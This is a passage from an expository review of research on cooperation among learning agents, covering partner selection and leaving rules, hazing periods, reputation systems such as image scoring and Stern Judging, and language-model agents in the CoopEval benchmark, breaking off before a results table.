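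Their agents have different preferences, which determine whom they accept and how they play, and the resulting payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, some agents may want the highest payoff for themselves and others the highest total for the pair, with payoffs again at 4, 3, 1 and 0. When the two kinds meet, the selfish agent defects, but the other still cooperates because this raises the pair's total from 2 to 4. Two agents of the second kind can reach a total of 6, so they leave their selfish partners for each other. The selfish agents would like to keep these partners but cannot force them to stay, so they end up with each other and earn 1 each, while the others earn 3 each.

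Wang and Wu prove a more general result for two-player games with a finite number of moves. If agents can see each other's preferences, those that value the pair's total payoff and also prefer partners of their own type never earn less on average than a competing type. The preference for one's own type isn't needed in this prisoner's dilemma, but it matters in games where the best total requires unequal roles, such as one player earning 8 and the other 2. In those games, agents of a competing type could always insist on the better role, and an agent that cared only about the total would accept the worse one.

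When preferences are hidden, a mild preference for one's own type may not be enough to sustain cooperation, because an agent might stay with a bad partner for fear that the next one will be worse. Wang and Wu show that cooperation can still prevail among agents that get no value at all from partners of another type, since they have nothing to lose by switching. This would be an awkward solution on a network with many developers, because each type of agent would want to deal only with its own kind, even if the others were just as cooperative. Wang and Wu also assume a very large population, no penalty for finding a new partner, and agents that do not learn new preferences.

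Simply letting agents refuse to play in Anastassacos and colleagues' game might bring little direct benefit to the agent that refuses. If an agent earns nothing when it doesn't play, a cooperator facing an exploitative visitor gets 0 whether it plays or refuses, and an agent that would retaliate gives up a payoff of 1 by refusing. By contrast, each agent in Wang and Wu's model has only one partner, so turning down a bad partner makes room for a better one. Ashlock and colleagues scored players on their average payoff, so a bad game could lower a player's score.

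Refusal could still help indirectly by protecting an agent's record. In the experiment, punishing a defector made a Tit-for-Tat player less popular. A player that could refuse to play with the defector would avoid both exploitation and a misleading record, as long as the system didn't count the refusal as a defection.

### Agents that want different things

The learners so far were all trained to maximize their own payoffs. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used a similar selection procedure and the same payoffs, but gave agents different goals. The nine types of agent were a selfish one, four intended to be pro-social and four anti-social counterparts. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type, and trained for 30,000 episodes.

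The pro-social rewards favour cooperation to different degrees. A utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, so cooperating always increases it by 2. A kindness agent gets a fixed reward for every cooperative move. A third type is penalised for defecting against a partner whose last action was cooperative, but not for defecting against others. The fourth type's reward is highest when both players receive the same payoff, so it gets as much reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

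A public record can help the anti-social types find partners to exploit. One of these types gets a reward for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The same reward trains its partner choice, so it has an incentive to choose cooperators. Tennant and colleagues therefore caution that the popular agents in a mixed population may not be the most cooperative. They also found that some moral types could steer selfish agents towards more cooperative behaviour. A few well-chosen agents might therefore help a developer who can't control the rest of the population, but the effect depends on which types are present.

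### Partner selection and punishment

Agents that can't avoid a defector may be able to make defection less rewarding by punishing it. Dasgupta and Musolesi combined partner selection with two kinds of punishment. In direct punishment, the two players could punish each other after a game. In third-party punishment, agents outside the game decided whether to punish the players. Populations usually had five agents, and an agent kept its chosen partner for ten rounds.

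The result depended on whether punishing a defector was profitable. A punisher lost 10 units and the target lost 3. In one version, the punisher got 7 units back if the target had defected, for a net loss of 3. No population learned to punish in this version, and all ended in defection, including those with partner selection. In the other version, the punisher got 12 units back, for a net gain of 2. All populations then learned to cooperate, with or without partner selection.

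Partner selection made a modest difference once punishment was profitable. Under direct punishment, it increased cooperation and smoothed out recurring bouts of defection. Under third-party punishment, it slightly slowed the rise of cooperation, perhaps because agents had more to learn at once. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, but direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward, since agents spent less on punishing each other. In a simulation, the 12 units are just a number in the reward function, but the operator of a real platform would have to pay them or collect them from the defectors.

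The experiment can't show whether punishment works better than partner selection, because no main condition had partner selection alone. The version with costly punishment comes closest, since its agents didn't learn to punish. Cooperation failed there, which seems to contradict Anastassacos and colleagues' success with partner selection. But the punishment networks still made at least 20% of their decisions at random, so agents kept fining cooperators and defectors arbitrarily. The populations were also smaller, and partners stayed together longer. Any of these differences could have prevented cooperation.

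A side experiment removed both mechanisms but still let agents base their moves on reputations and past encounters. All the agents ended up defecting. Seeing a partner's record was not enough to make these learners cooperate when they could respond to it only through their own next move.

### Networks in which agents cut and form links

In many systems, agents play with their neighbours in a network instead of searching for a new partner every round. They choose partners by cutting some links and forming others. Russell and colleagues describe this as a weak form of ostracism, because defectors can't keep exploiting the same cooperators, while cooperators can still play with each other.

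Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) studied how fast agents must change their links compared with how fast they change their strategies. In their model, cooperators prevail if links change quickly enough. A simplified calculation with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why speed matters. Suppose a cooperator needs m rounds to cut its link to a defector, and agents compare earnings every L rounds and copy whoever has earned more. The defector has earned 3m from the link by the time it loses it. A link between two cooperators survives and has earned each of them 2L by the time of the comparison. The cooperators' link is worth more if

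2L > 3m

If cutting a link takes one round, cooperation still prevails when agents compare earnings every two rounds. If it takes ten, they must wait more than 15 rounds between comparisons, because they would otherwise copy a defector before losing links had reduced its earnings.

The calculation assumes that the defector doesn't replace the lost link. If it can immediately link to another cooperator, it earns 3 in every round and stays ahead no matter how quickly its victims leave. Fast cutting therefore needs to be combined with some control over new links. Fu and colleagues (2008) modelled one kind of control, in which agents use reputation when they switch partners. According to Anastassacos and colleagues, the model's switching rules penalise agents with low reputations, and the network determines how much information each agent has.

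Experiments with people support the basic idea. Rand and colleagues (2011) found that cooperation held up when people could update their links frequently. In the 2012 experiment by Wang, Suri and Watts, either player could end a link, but both had to agree to form one, so a defector could lose partners and couldn't force itself on new ones. By contrast, any of the learning agents studied by Anastassacos and colleagues could impose a game on any other, and the agents reached cooperation only after a long period of exploitation.

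## Letting agents leave a partner

In the weakest kind of partner selection, agents can leave a partner but can't choose the next one. After each round, either agent can end the partnership without the other's consent. The system then pairs all free agents at random. An agent only needs to see what its own partner did, so nobody has to rank agents or search through records.

### How leaving sorts the population

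Under the Out-for-Tat rule, an agent leaves a partner who defected and stays with one who cooperated. If everyone follows it, two cooperators who meet stay together and every other pair splits up. Cooperators therefore disappear from the pool of free agents, while defectors keep returning to it.

Suppose half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and they play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In the first round, half of the cooperators meet another cooperator and stay together. Defectors now outnumber cooperators two to one in the pool, so only a third of the remaining cooperators find a cooperating partner in the second round. After n rounds, 1/(n + 1) of the cooperators are still searching.

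| Round | Cooperators with a cooperative partner | Average payoff of cooperators | Average payoff of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.70 | 0.30 |

By the fourth round, cooperators have also earned more in total. Sorting is slower when cooperators are rare. If they make up 10% of the population, half of them are still searching after nine rounds.

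Behaviour is fixed in this example, so all the cooperators' gain comes from sorting. Agents that can change their behaviour also have an incentive to cooperate, because a defector loses its partner and has to find another in a pool of mostly defectors.

### Learning when to leave

Earlier simulations forced agents to follow Out-for-Tat. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) tested whether agents would learn it on their own. Twenty Q-learners played episodes of 20 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent could see its current partner's last action, even if that action was against someone else, so a defector that left could not hide its latest defection from its next partner.

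The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes. By episode 3,000, many had learned either to follow Out-for-Tat or to stay with any partner. Cooperation started to spread only after that. It overtook mutual defection around episode 20,000, reached nearly 80% at episode 100,000 and settled near 85% in longer runs. With random matching, the same agents quickly ended up defecting.

Agents learn Out-for-Tat, the rule of leaving partners who defect, more easily than they learn to cooperate because it doesn't require them to change how they play. An agent earns more with a cooperative partner whether it cooperates or defects itself. But once many agents leave defectors, a defector can't keep its cooperative partners, and defection becomes less profitable. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation rose sooner but ended at a similar level.

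The result may depend on how the agents explored. Their random moves became rarer as they became more certain which action was better, and Leung and Turrini warn that a constant exploration rate might not work as well. At the 5% rate that Anastassacos and colleagues used, accidental defections would break up the average cooperative pair after about 20 rounds under Out-for-Tat.

### How different the agents must be

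Russell and colleagues, whose proof that agents must differ came up earlier, also calculated how much difference is needed. Each agent has some probability of cooperating, which doesn't depend on what its partner just did. In an episode of two rounds under Out-for-Tat, the learning process pushes agents towards cooperation if

b × Var − 2c > 0

where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Cooperating in the first round lets an agent keep a partner that also cooperated. This raises the expected cooperation of its second-round partner by exactly Var, which is worth b × Var. The 2c is the cost of cooperating in both rounds.

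The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so the formula requires b > 8c (Russell and colleagues state the weaker condition b > 4c). The donation game with b = 3c doesn't meet this requirement even if half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Longer episodes relax the requirement because an agent can benefit from a good partner for more rounds.

The opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds. It traps defectors with each other, although it doesn't reward cooperators with lasting partners. If pairs always stay together or always split up, the population ends up defecting.

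In simulations with 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the formula requires a variance above 0.067. The starting population in the main simulation had a variance of 0.05, yet a group of cooperators formed alongside a group of defectors. Chance differences in the agents' experiences probably made up the shortfall. In another simulation, all agents started with the same 50% probability of cooperating, and raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative group, because larger learning steps let chance create bigger differences between agents.

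### Does loyalty block cooperation?

In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) studied 1,000 agents in a network with an average of 30 neighbours each. The hardest game they used was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The agents learned when to cut a link, but they copied their moves from neighbours, preferring neighbours that earned more. When a pair split up, one of the two agents got a new neighbour at random.

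In this game, more than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first 200,000 of a million steps, however fast links changed. But cooperation took over only when agents changed links quickly compared with how often they copied each other, as in the model by Santos and colleagues described earlier. Where defection won, some agents went back to staying with every neighbour. Leung and colleagues call this loyalty and conclude that agents must overcome it to reach full cooperation. They suggest that agents stay because a random replacement could be even worse.

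The payoffs don't support that explanation. An agent that stays with a defector earns 0 if it defects and −1 if it cooperates, and it can't do worse by leaving. If almost everyone defects, a defector earns 0 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to learn either rule. Loyalty here may result from failed cooperation more than it causes it. Leung and colleagues themselves point to indifference in the snowdrift game, where cooperating alone is better than mutual defection. In the most extreme version of that game, cooperators earned the same from defectors as from other cooperators. Staying became common, and cooperation leveled off at about 80%.

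When the experimenters imposed Out-for-Tat, changing links very quickly reduced overall cooperation because some defectors ended up in isolated pairs. These defectors could not cut their only link and had no cooperator to copy.

### When the next partner knows nothing

In Leung and Turrini's experiment, a new partner could see an agent's last move. If new partners can't see this, an agent can exploit one partner, leave, and do the same to the next. Letting agents choose their partners freely may not prevent this. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) found that agents failed to sustain cooperation when they could choose anyone but knew only their own past games. Letting one random agent observe each game raised mutual cooperation above 90%.

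Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed this information from the leaving game. They again used 20 agents, 20 rounds per episode and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ran 20 simulations. Each agent learned one policy for its first game with a partner, when it knew nothing about that partner, and another for all later games together, which could respond to the partner's last move. The agents went through five phases:

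| Episodes | First game with a partner | Later games with that partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, and many then stay | Behaviour is unsettled and agents often leave |
| 100–10,000 | Defection continues | Defection grows, and agents begin to learn Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000–100,000 | Most agents stay, or leave only partners that cooperated | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common leaving rule |
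| 100,000–1 million | Little changes | Constant cooperation and Tit-for-Tat replace constant defection |
| After 1 million | Most agents defect and stay | Most agents cooperate or play Tit-for-Tat |

When agents could not see a new partner's last move, cooperation became stable only after about a million episodes, compared with tens of thousands when they could. The two experiments used different versions of Q-learning, so the missing information may not explain the whole delay. Cooperation reached 75% after 5 million episodes and remained near that level.

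An agent that has exploited a cooperator has a reason to leave, because it may face retaliation if it stays and might find another cooperator elsewhere. As long as some agents behave like this, cooperating with a stranger is risky. An agent can avoid that risk by defecting first, and if it then stays, a partnership can still develop.

Tit-for-Tat makes it harder to move from opening defection to cooperation. Two Tit-for-Tat players that have just defected on each other will both defect again, unless one of them makes a random move. If one agent cooperates anyway, the other will defect once more before it cooperates, and by then the first agent will have left if it follows Out-for-Tat. The easiest way to start cooperating is for both agents to ignore the opening defection, and having to do this may have contributed to the slow learning.

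At the end, about a quarter of agents were still leaving their partners each round. New partnerships usually began with mutual defection, which may explain much of the remaining defection.

### How long a hazing period has to be

Opening rounds of mutual defection, called a hazing period, discourage exploitation because an agent that loses its partner has to repeat them with the next one.

Suppose every new pair defects for k rounds and then cooperates for as long as it lasts. An exploiter goes through the k rounds with its partner, earning P each time, then defects when the partner first cooperates and earns T. It leaves and starts again elsewhere. Its average payoff per round is

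(kP + T)/(k + 1)

A patient agent that keeps cooperating earns R per round in the long run, because the opening rounds make up an ever smaller part of the partnership. Exploitation is worse than cooperation if

(kP + T)/(k + 1) < R

which simplifies to

k > (T − R)/(R − P)

The numerator is what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is what it loses in each hazing round. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, both equal 2, so k must be greater than 1. Without hazing, an exploiter earns 5 per round. One hazing round reduces its average to (1 + 5)/2 = 3, the same as a cooperator's. Two rounds reduce it to (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.33, so cooperating earns more.

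In the donation game, the condition becomes k > c/(b − c). With c = 1, one round of hazing is enough when b = 3, but b = 1.2 requires more than five rounds.

Impatient agents may need a longer hazing period because they give less weight to the later losses from starting again. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, an agent that defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next k rounds, where k is the length of the hazing period. If the discount factor is γ, cooperation is better when γ + γ² + … + γᵏ > 1. Two hazing rounds are enough if γ is above about 0.62. Longer periods lower this threshold, but never below 0.5.

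Hazing works without records or lasting identities because agents treat every newcomer with the same suspicion, so an exploiter gains nothing by changing its name. However, an honest agent whose partner has disappeared bears the same burden as an exploiter, as it would with an entry fee for new identities. In the opening rounds, two agents could do low-value tasks instead of hostile acts, as long as neither can gain much from the other until those tasks are done.

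### Why one round was enough for the learners

The learners in *Defection at First Sight* cooperated after only one round of hazing, although by this calculation one round just breaks even. Part of the reason is that the experiment gave each agent one policy for the first game and another for all later games, so an agent couldn't plan to defect twice and then cooperate.

Russell and colleagues argue that one round deterred exploitation because an agent that leaves has to find a new partner in a mixed population, rather than just restart the same relationship. The calculation above assumes that every new partner will cooperate in the second game. Suppose only a share s of free agents cooperates and the rest defect. An exploiter then earns 1 in the first game and an average of 1 + 4s in the second, or 1 + 2s per game. This is less than 3 whenever s is below 1. If three quarters of free agents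 cooperate in the second game, the exploiter earns 2.5 per game.

So if the pool is even slightly worse than the population, one round of hazing is enough for patient agents. The pool was probably much worse, since cooperators in stable pairs never returned to it. In one simulation that Russell and colleagues examined closely, all the cooperative agents had paired up by episode 5 million, and the defectors could only exploit each other. Tit-for-Tat players also reduce s, because they respond to an opening defection by defecting in the second game.

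The explanation is therefore plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. A direct test would compare the normal pool with one that always supplied a partner willing to cooperate in the second game.

In another version, agents had separate policies for the first game, the second game, and all games from the third on. Most defected in the first two games and cooperated from the third on, as the calculation suggests. But mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of possible strategies and frequent switching, which made it harder to learn which strategies worked. A longer hazing period also directly reduces the share of games in which agents cooperate.

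### Populations can settle on too much hazing

The shortest hazing period that deters exploitation gives a population the highest payoff, but agents may not settle on it. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models an infinite population in which each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves and then repeats the last move indefinitely. If two partners' moves differ, both start their sequences again. Sequences that earn above-average payoffs become more common.

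When agents are patient and the payoffs are 5, 3 and 1, a cooperative sequence is stable only if it starts with two defections and ends with cooperation. The moves in between can be any mixture of the two. For sequences of seven moves, 16 cooperative sequences are stable, and so is constant defection. The most efficient stable sequence is two defections followed by constant cooperation.

Russell and colleagues estimated how often each sequence would take over by trying 100,000 random starting populations. Sequences with longer hazing periods tended to take over more often, and the most efficient sequence became less likely to do so as the agents' sequences got longer.

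Suppose one group of patient agents defects twice before cooperating and another defects three times. Within each group, agents eventually cooperate and average 3 points per round. When agents from different groups meet, the two-defection agent cooperates in round three while the other defects, and both then restart their sequences. The two-defection agent averages (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, and the other averages (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or 2.33. The two-defection sequence spreads only if more than 7/9 of the population (about 78%) already uses it. If the groups start out equal in size, the three-defection sequence spreads instead.

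Longer sequences make it easier to avoid permanent defection. For patient agents, a third of the random starting populations end in constant defection when sequences have three moves, compared with at most 1/11 when they have seven. But these populations start with some followers of every sequence. A population in which everyone always defects stays that way, because a single cooperator would only be exploited.

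How much agents lose from excessive hazing depends on how often partnerships end by accident. If they never do, patient agents lose almost nothing from a few extra rounds at the start. If 10% of partnerships restart by accident each round, agents average a payoff of 2.62 per round with two hazing rounds but only 2.18 with five. Two rounds are enough to make exploitation unprofitable at restart rates up to 38%, and five raise that limit to 49%, so the extra rounds help little unless accidental breakups are very common.

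## Judging strangers by reputation

A hazing period burdens every new pair because one of the two might be an exploiter. Agents that know how a newcomer has treated others can judge it before they interact, and so can avoid this burden.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention that an agent can use such a record to decide whether to help a partner the system has assigned, or whom to meet in the first place. The earlier experiments with visible records tested the choice of partner, while the theory of indirect reciprocity deals mainly with assigned partners. The difference matters because refusing to help an assigned partner goes on an agent's own record, while passing over a candidate does not necessarily do so.

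### Image scoring

The simplest reputation is a count of good and bad deeds. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models players who meet at random and play a donation game, in which only one of the two, the donor, can help. Helping raises the donor's image score by 1 and refusing lowers it by 1. Each player's strategy is a threshold k, and a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least the donor's k. Everyone starts with a score of 0, so players with k at or below 0 help newcomers.

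Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b ten times as large as c, and gave successful strategies more offspring. After 166 generations, all players used k = 0, the strictest threshold that still lets a donor help a newcomer. Players averaged 2.5 encounters per generation and almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity can't explain the result.

With occasional mutations, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. When nobody defects, players that help everyone earn as much as those that check scores, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them and take over, until players that check scores return.

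### How many records agents must know

Nowak and Sigmund also solved a version in which a player's score is good or bad depending only on its last act as a donor. Discriminators help recipients with good scores and refuse those with bad ones. A discriminator knows a recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

Suppose almost everyone is a discriminator. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator earns b − c. A defector saves the cost, but it gets help only from donors that don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. Discriminators do better if

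b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators earn more than defectors only if agents know more than a third of the records. If they know half, a discriminator earns 2 and a defector 1.5. If they know a fifth, the defector earns more, at 2.4. The same threshold applies to the index of assortativity.

This calculation ignores the start, when every defector still has a good score and can collect help. For discriminators to be stable, the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 2 rounds if agents know every record, 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40%. Getting cooperation started is harder, because even with complete records and ten rounds on average, discriminators spread only if they already make up about 41% of the population.

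Players find it harder to know enough of the others' records as the group grows. When about ten players observed each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Agents on a large network would have to share their observations with one another.

### When a refusal is justified

Image scoring is flawed because it penalizes justified refusals to help. For example, agent D refuses to help someone and gets a bad score. The system then makes A the donor and D the recipient. A refuses, as a discriminator should, and its score turns bad too. When B next meets A as a possible recipient, B sees only that A's last act was a refusal, so B also refuses.

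With b = 3 and c = 1, A ends up with 0. If A had helped D, it would have lost 1 and then received 3 from B, for a total of 2. A does better by helping a defector, and if all agents reason this way, defectors get as much help as anyone. B now has a bad score too, though neither A nor B exploited anybody.

Accidents make this worse. Suppose all agents are discriminators, each acts as donor once per round, and 1% of attempts to help fail. A donor ends the round with a good score only if its recipient has a good score and its help succeeds, so the share of agents with good scores shrinks by 1% each round. After 69 rounds, half the agents have bad scores, and nothing in the rule reverses the decline.

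Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help. When they let low-scoring donors help anyone to raise their scores, 70% to 80% of encounters were cooperative. Unconditional defectors were still the most common single strategy, because they benefited from this indiscriminate help.

### Rules that consider the recipient

A better remedy is to judge a refusal by who was refused. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) sorts assessment rules by the information they need. First-order rules such as image scoring use only the donor's act. Second-order rules add the recipient's reputation, and third-order rules also add the donor's own previous reputation. The table compares image scoring with two second-order rules:

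| Donor's act | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, A keeps its good reputation after refusing D, so B helps A. Agents can also recover from accidents under these rules, because an agent with a bad reputation regains a good one with its next proper act. If 1% of intended help fails, about 99% of agents have a good reputation at any time.

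*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts how Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, known as the leading eight. A third-order rule covers eight cases, so 256 rules are possible. The leading eight agree on five of the cases: any donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. They differ only in how they judge donors who help bad recipients and bad donors who refuse bad recipients.

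Simple Standing and Stern Judging both belong to the leading eight. Stern Judging is stricter because it penalises agents for helping a recipient with a bad reputation. This penalty keeps unconditional helpers from spreading and letting defectors spread too, but an agent that helps without checking the recipient's record risks its own reputation.

### When agents disagree about who is good

The leading eight were designed for public reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the original framework as one in which a central authority notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. If agents judge for themselves, they may disagree about whether another agent is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight were no longer stable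 when such agents sometimes misperceived an act. Even when one of the eight evolved, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common.

A single mistake can spread because each judgement depends on earlier ones. Suppose B correctly thinks D is bad, while C misread D's last act and thinks D is good. Both use Stern Judging, and both see A refuse to help D. B now rates A good and C rates A bad, so they will also disagree about the next agent that deals with A. If A had helped D, B and C would still have disagreed about A, with their ratings reversed.

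If each observer independently misjudges 1% of acts, two observers who start in full agreement disagree on a quarter of the population after each agent has acted as donor about 17 times. In the long run they disagree on half of it, as they would if each judged by coin toss. A lower error rate only delays this. Under image scoring, the same errors would leave them disagreeing on only 2% of agents, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation. Simple Standing produces an intermediate level of disagreement, because all observers approve of help and can disagree only over refusals.

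One remedy is to make reputations public again. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, suggest that efficient gossip or a central judge could do this. A central judge still makes mistakes, but everyone then shares the same wrong opinion of an agent, and that agent's next act can correct it.

Generosity is another possible remedy. Agents could sometimes help a partner they consider bad, or forgive an act that their rule condemns. But observers who forgive at random and independently create new disagreements.

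A third approach rates reputation on a continuous scale instead of labelling agents good or bad. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, incomplete information mainly affected how the population settled and did not change the overall conclusion. The analysis covers small disturbances to a cooperative population, so it doesn't show that agents could recover from widespread disagreement.

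### Learning what a label means

All these models assume that agents already know what a good reputation is. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), an early study with simple Q-learners, tested whether agents could learn this. Ten agents met at random and saw each other's labels, 0 or 1, which a central judge assigned by Stern Judging. With b = 5 and c = 1, a model in which agents copy successful others predicts about 70% cooperation. The Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that gave everyone label 0 regardless of behaviour. Even at b = 10, they reached only 40% cooperation.

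One difficulty is that the labels have no built-in meaning. If all agents help only those with label 1, Stern Judging gives everyone label 1 and they all cooperate. The same is true of label 0. But a population divided between the two interpretations cannot cooperate consistently. If everyone ignores the labels and defects, no agent gains by changing alone.

When about 20% of the population were fixed agents that always helped agents labelled 1 and refused those labelled 0, the learners reliably adopted the same rule.

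The experimenters also tried adding a self-play reward, the payoff an agent's policy would earn against a copy of itself. If this payoff has weight s in the total reward, switching from defection to cooperation changes the reward by sb − c. Cooperation is therefore better when s exceeds c/b, as if the agent met its own type that much more often. Anastassacos and colleagues also compare self-play to assortative matching. But self-play doesn't determine which label agents should help. Almost 90% of them learned to respond to labels, but some read the labels the opposite way from the rest, and cooperation reached only 75%. Adding 5% fixed agents raised it to at least 90%.

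The task was much harder when learners also had to assign the labels, which earned them no reward. Even with half the population fixed, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward raised overall cooperation to 80%, and the agents mostly settled on image scoring, despite its flaw. Filling half of an open network with fixed agents would be hard, and an owner who cares only about profit has no reason to add a self-play reward.

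*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes another obstacle, which is that the reward for helping comes later and from a different agent, after an observer's judgement has changed how that agent behaves. Standard learning methods have trouble connecting the help to the reward. Lin and colleagues built a learner that uses public observations to model how others judge and act, then calculates how its own behaviour would affect the help it receives. Against a fixed population, it reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, while standard methods learned to treat every partner alike. A newcomer could therefore learn to fit into a working reputation system, but the experiment doesn't show that a population of such learners would agree on what the reputation labels mean.

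### Fairness between groups

Smit and Santos made the connection easier to learn by having agents credit any help they received to their own latest act as a donor. They split 50 Q-learners into a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5. Agents could see whether a partner belonged to their own group, and the assessment rule could judge acts within a group differently from acts between groups. Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group.

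They first analysed all 256 possible rules mathematically. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas a defecting minority doesn't prevent the majority from cooperating. Some rules that treat the groups differently allow a stable outcome in which majority members help only each other and the minority always defects. The rules that achieved the most cooperation and fairness used Simple Standing or Stern Judging within groups and one of the two between groups.

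When agents had to learn, several of these rules produced less cooperation, less fairness or both, even with b/c = 10. Stern Judging and its close variants lost very little, but with smaller benefits they too needed enough agents to start out as cooperators. An operator who chooses a rule only because it is stable in theory may therefore find that agents never learn to cooperate under it.

### Learning how to judge others

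Recent systems let agents learn their own assessment rules. Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played with four neighbours and learned both how to act and how to rate them. The higher an agent's reputation, the more of its game payoff counted in training.

With payoffs of T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.3, this method produced 98% cooperation. Agents that could see reputations but trained on their ordinary payoffs did not cooperate at all. In a milder dilemma, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, seeing reputations was enough to produce 95% cooperation. Cooperation in the harder game therefore depended on a training reward that the designers had imposed. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation instead changes how agents use social information when they learn, without directly rewarding cooperation.

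Ren and colleagues also penalised agents for rating a neighbour differently from how other agents rated it. A small penalty worked best. When the penalty counted as much as the game payoffs, agents cooperated less in the hardest dilemma tested, perhaps because they prioritised matching each other's ratings over rating behaviour correctly. Part of the benefit came from cooperators forming clusters on the grid, which protected them from defectors.

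Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise this reward in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Suppose half of an agent's payoff always counts and the other half is multiplied by its reputation, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a helper loses 1 when a defector exploits it, that loss counts as 1 if the helper has a perfect reputation but only 0.5 if it has the worst. A better reputation also increases gains, but early in training, when exploitation is common, the larger losses can discourage helping.

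Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, learns how to judge and how to act without any reward for reputation. But it pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours', so the agents don't come to agree through payoffs alone. The researchers placed one COOPER agent among nine that helped only partners with a reputation above 0.5. The COOPER agent cooperated enough to pass this threshold and gave good ratings to those that then cooperated. When it held a central position in the network, the others began to help each other as well.

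Populations of ten COOPER agents also learned to cooperate from scratch. However, when every agent could share opinions with every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and to help those they had defected against. The leading eight generally do the opposite. An agent trained elsewhere might therefore misread a reputation that works well among the agents that created it.

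The COOPER agents could meet the same partner repeatedly and based part of their assessment of it on their last two encounters, so they were not always judging strangers. Direct reciprocity may therefore explain some of the cooperation. Cooperation fell sharply when Song and colleagues removed the opinions of neighbours, and it never emerged when they removed the assessments based on direct experience.

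## Reputation and gossip among language-model agents

Language-model agents can read an account of another agent's past behaviour and interpret a word like "selfish", whereas simple learners have to discover by trial and error what a reputation label means. Language-model agents still have to decide whether to act on that information, and whether a good reputation of their own is worth what they must give up for it.

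### Reading a partner's history

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 in the CoopEval benchmark, telling each to maximize its own points. The recent models almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games.

The benchmark has four main games. Its prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with a constant added to the payoffs. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, but the seller who named it gets 2 more and the other 2 less. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

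Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around these games. In the reputation version, agents met random new co-players in every round and saw what had happened in each co-player's last three rounds. A deeper version also showed the recent records of the co-player's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners. The prompt gave an 80% chance of another round. In the repetition version, the same agents kept playing each other. Mediation let agents hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew in advance. Contracts let them agree on payments that depended on their moves. Agents could not choose or refuse a partner in any version.

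In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games follow from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues list.

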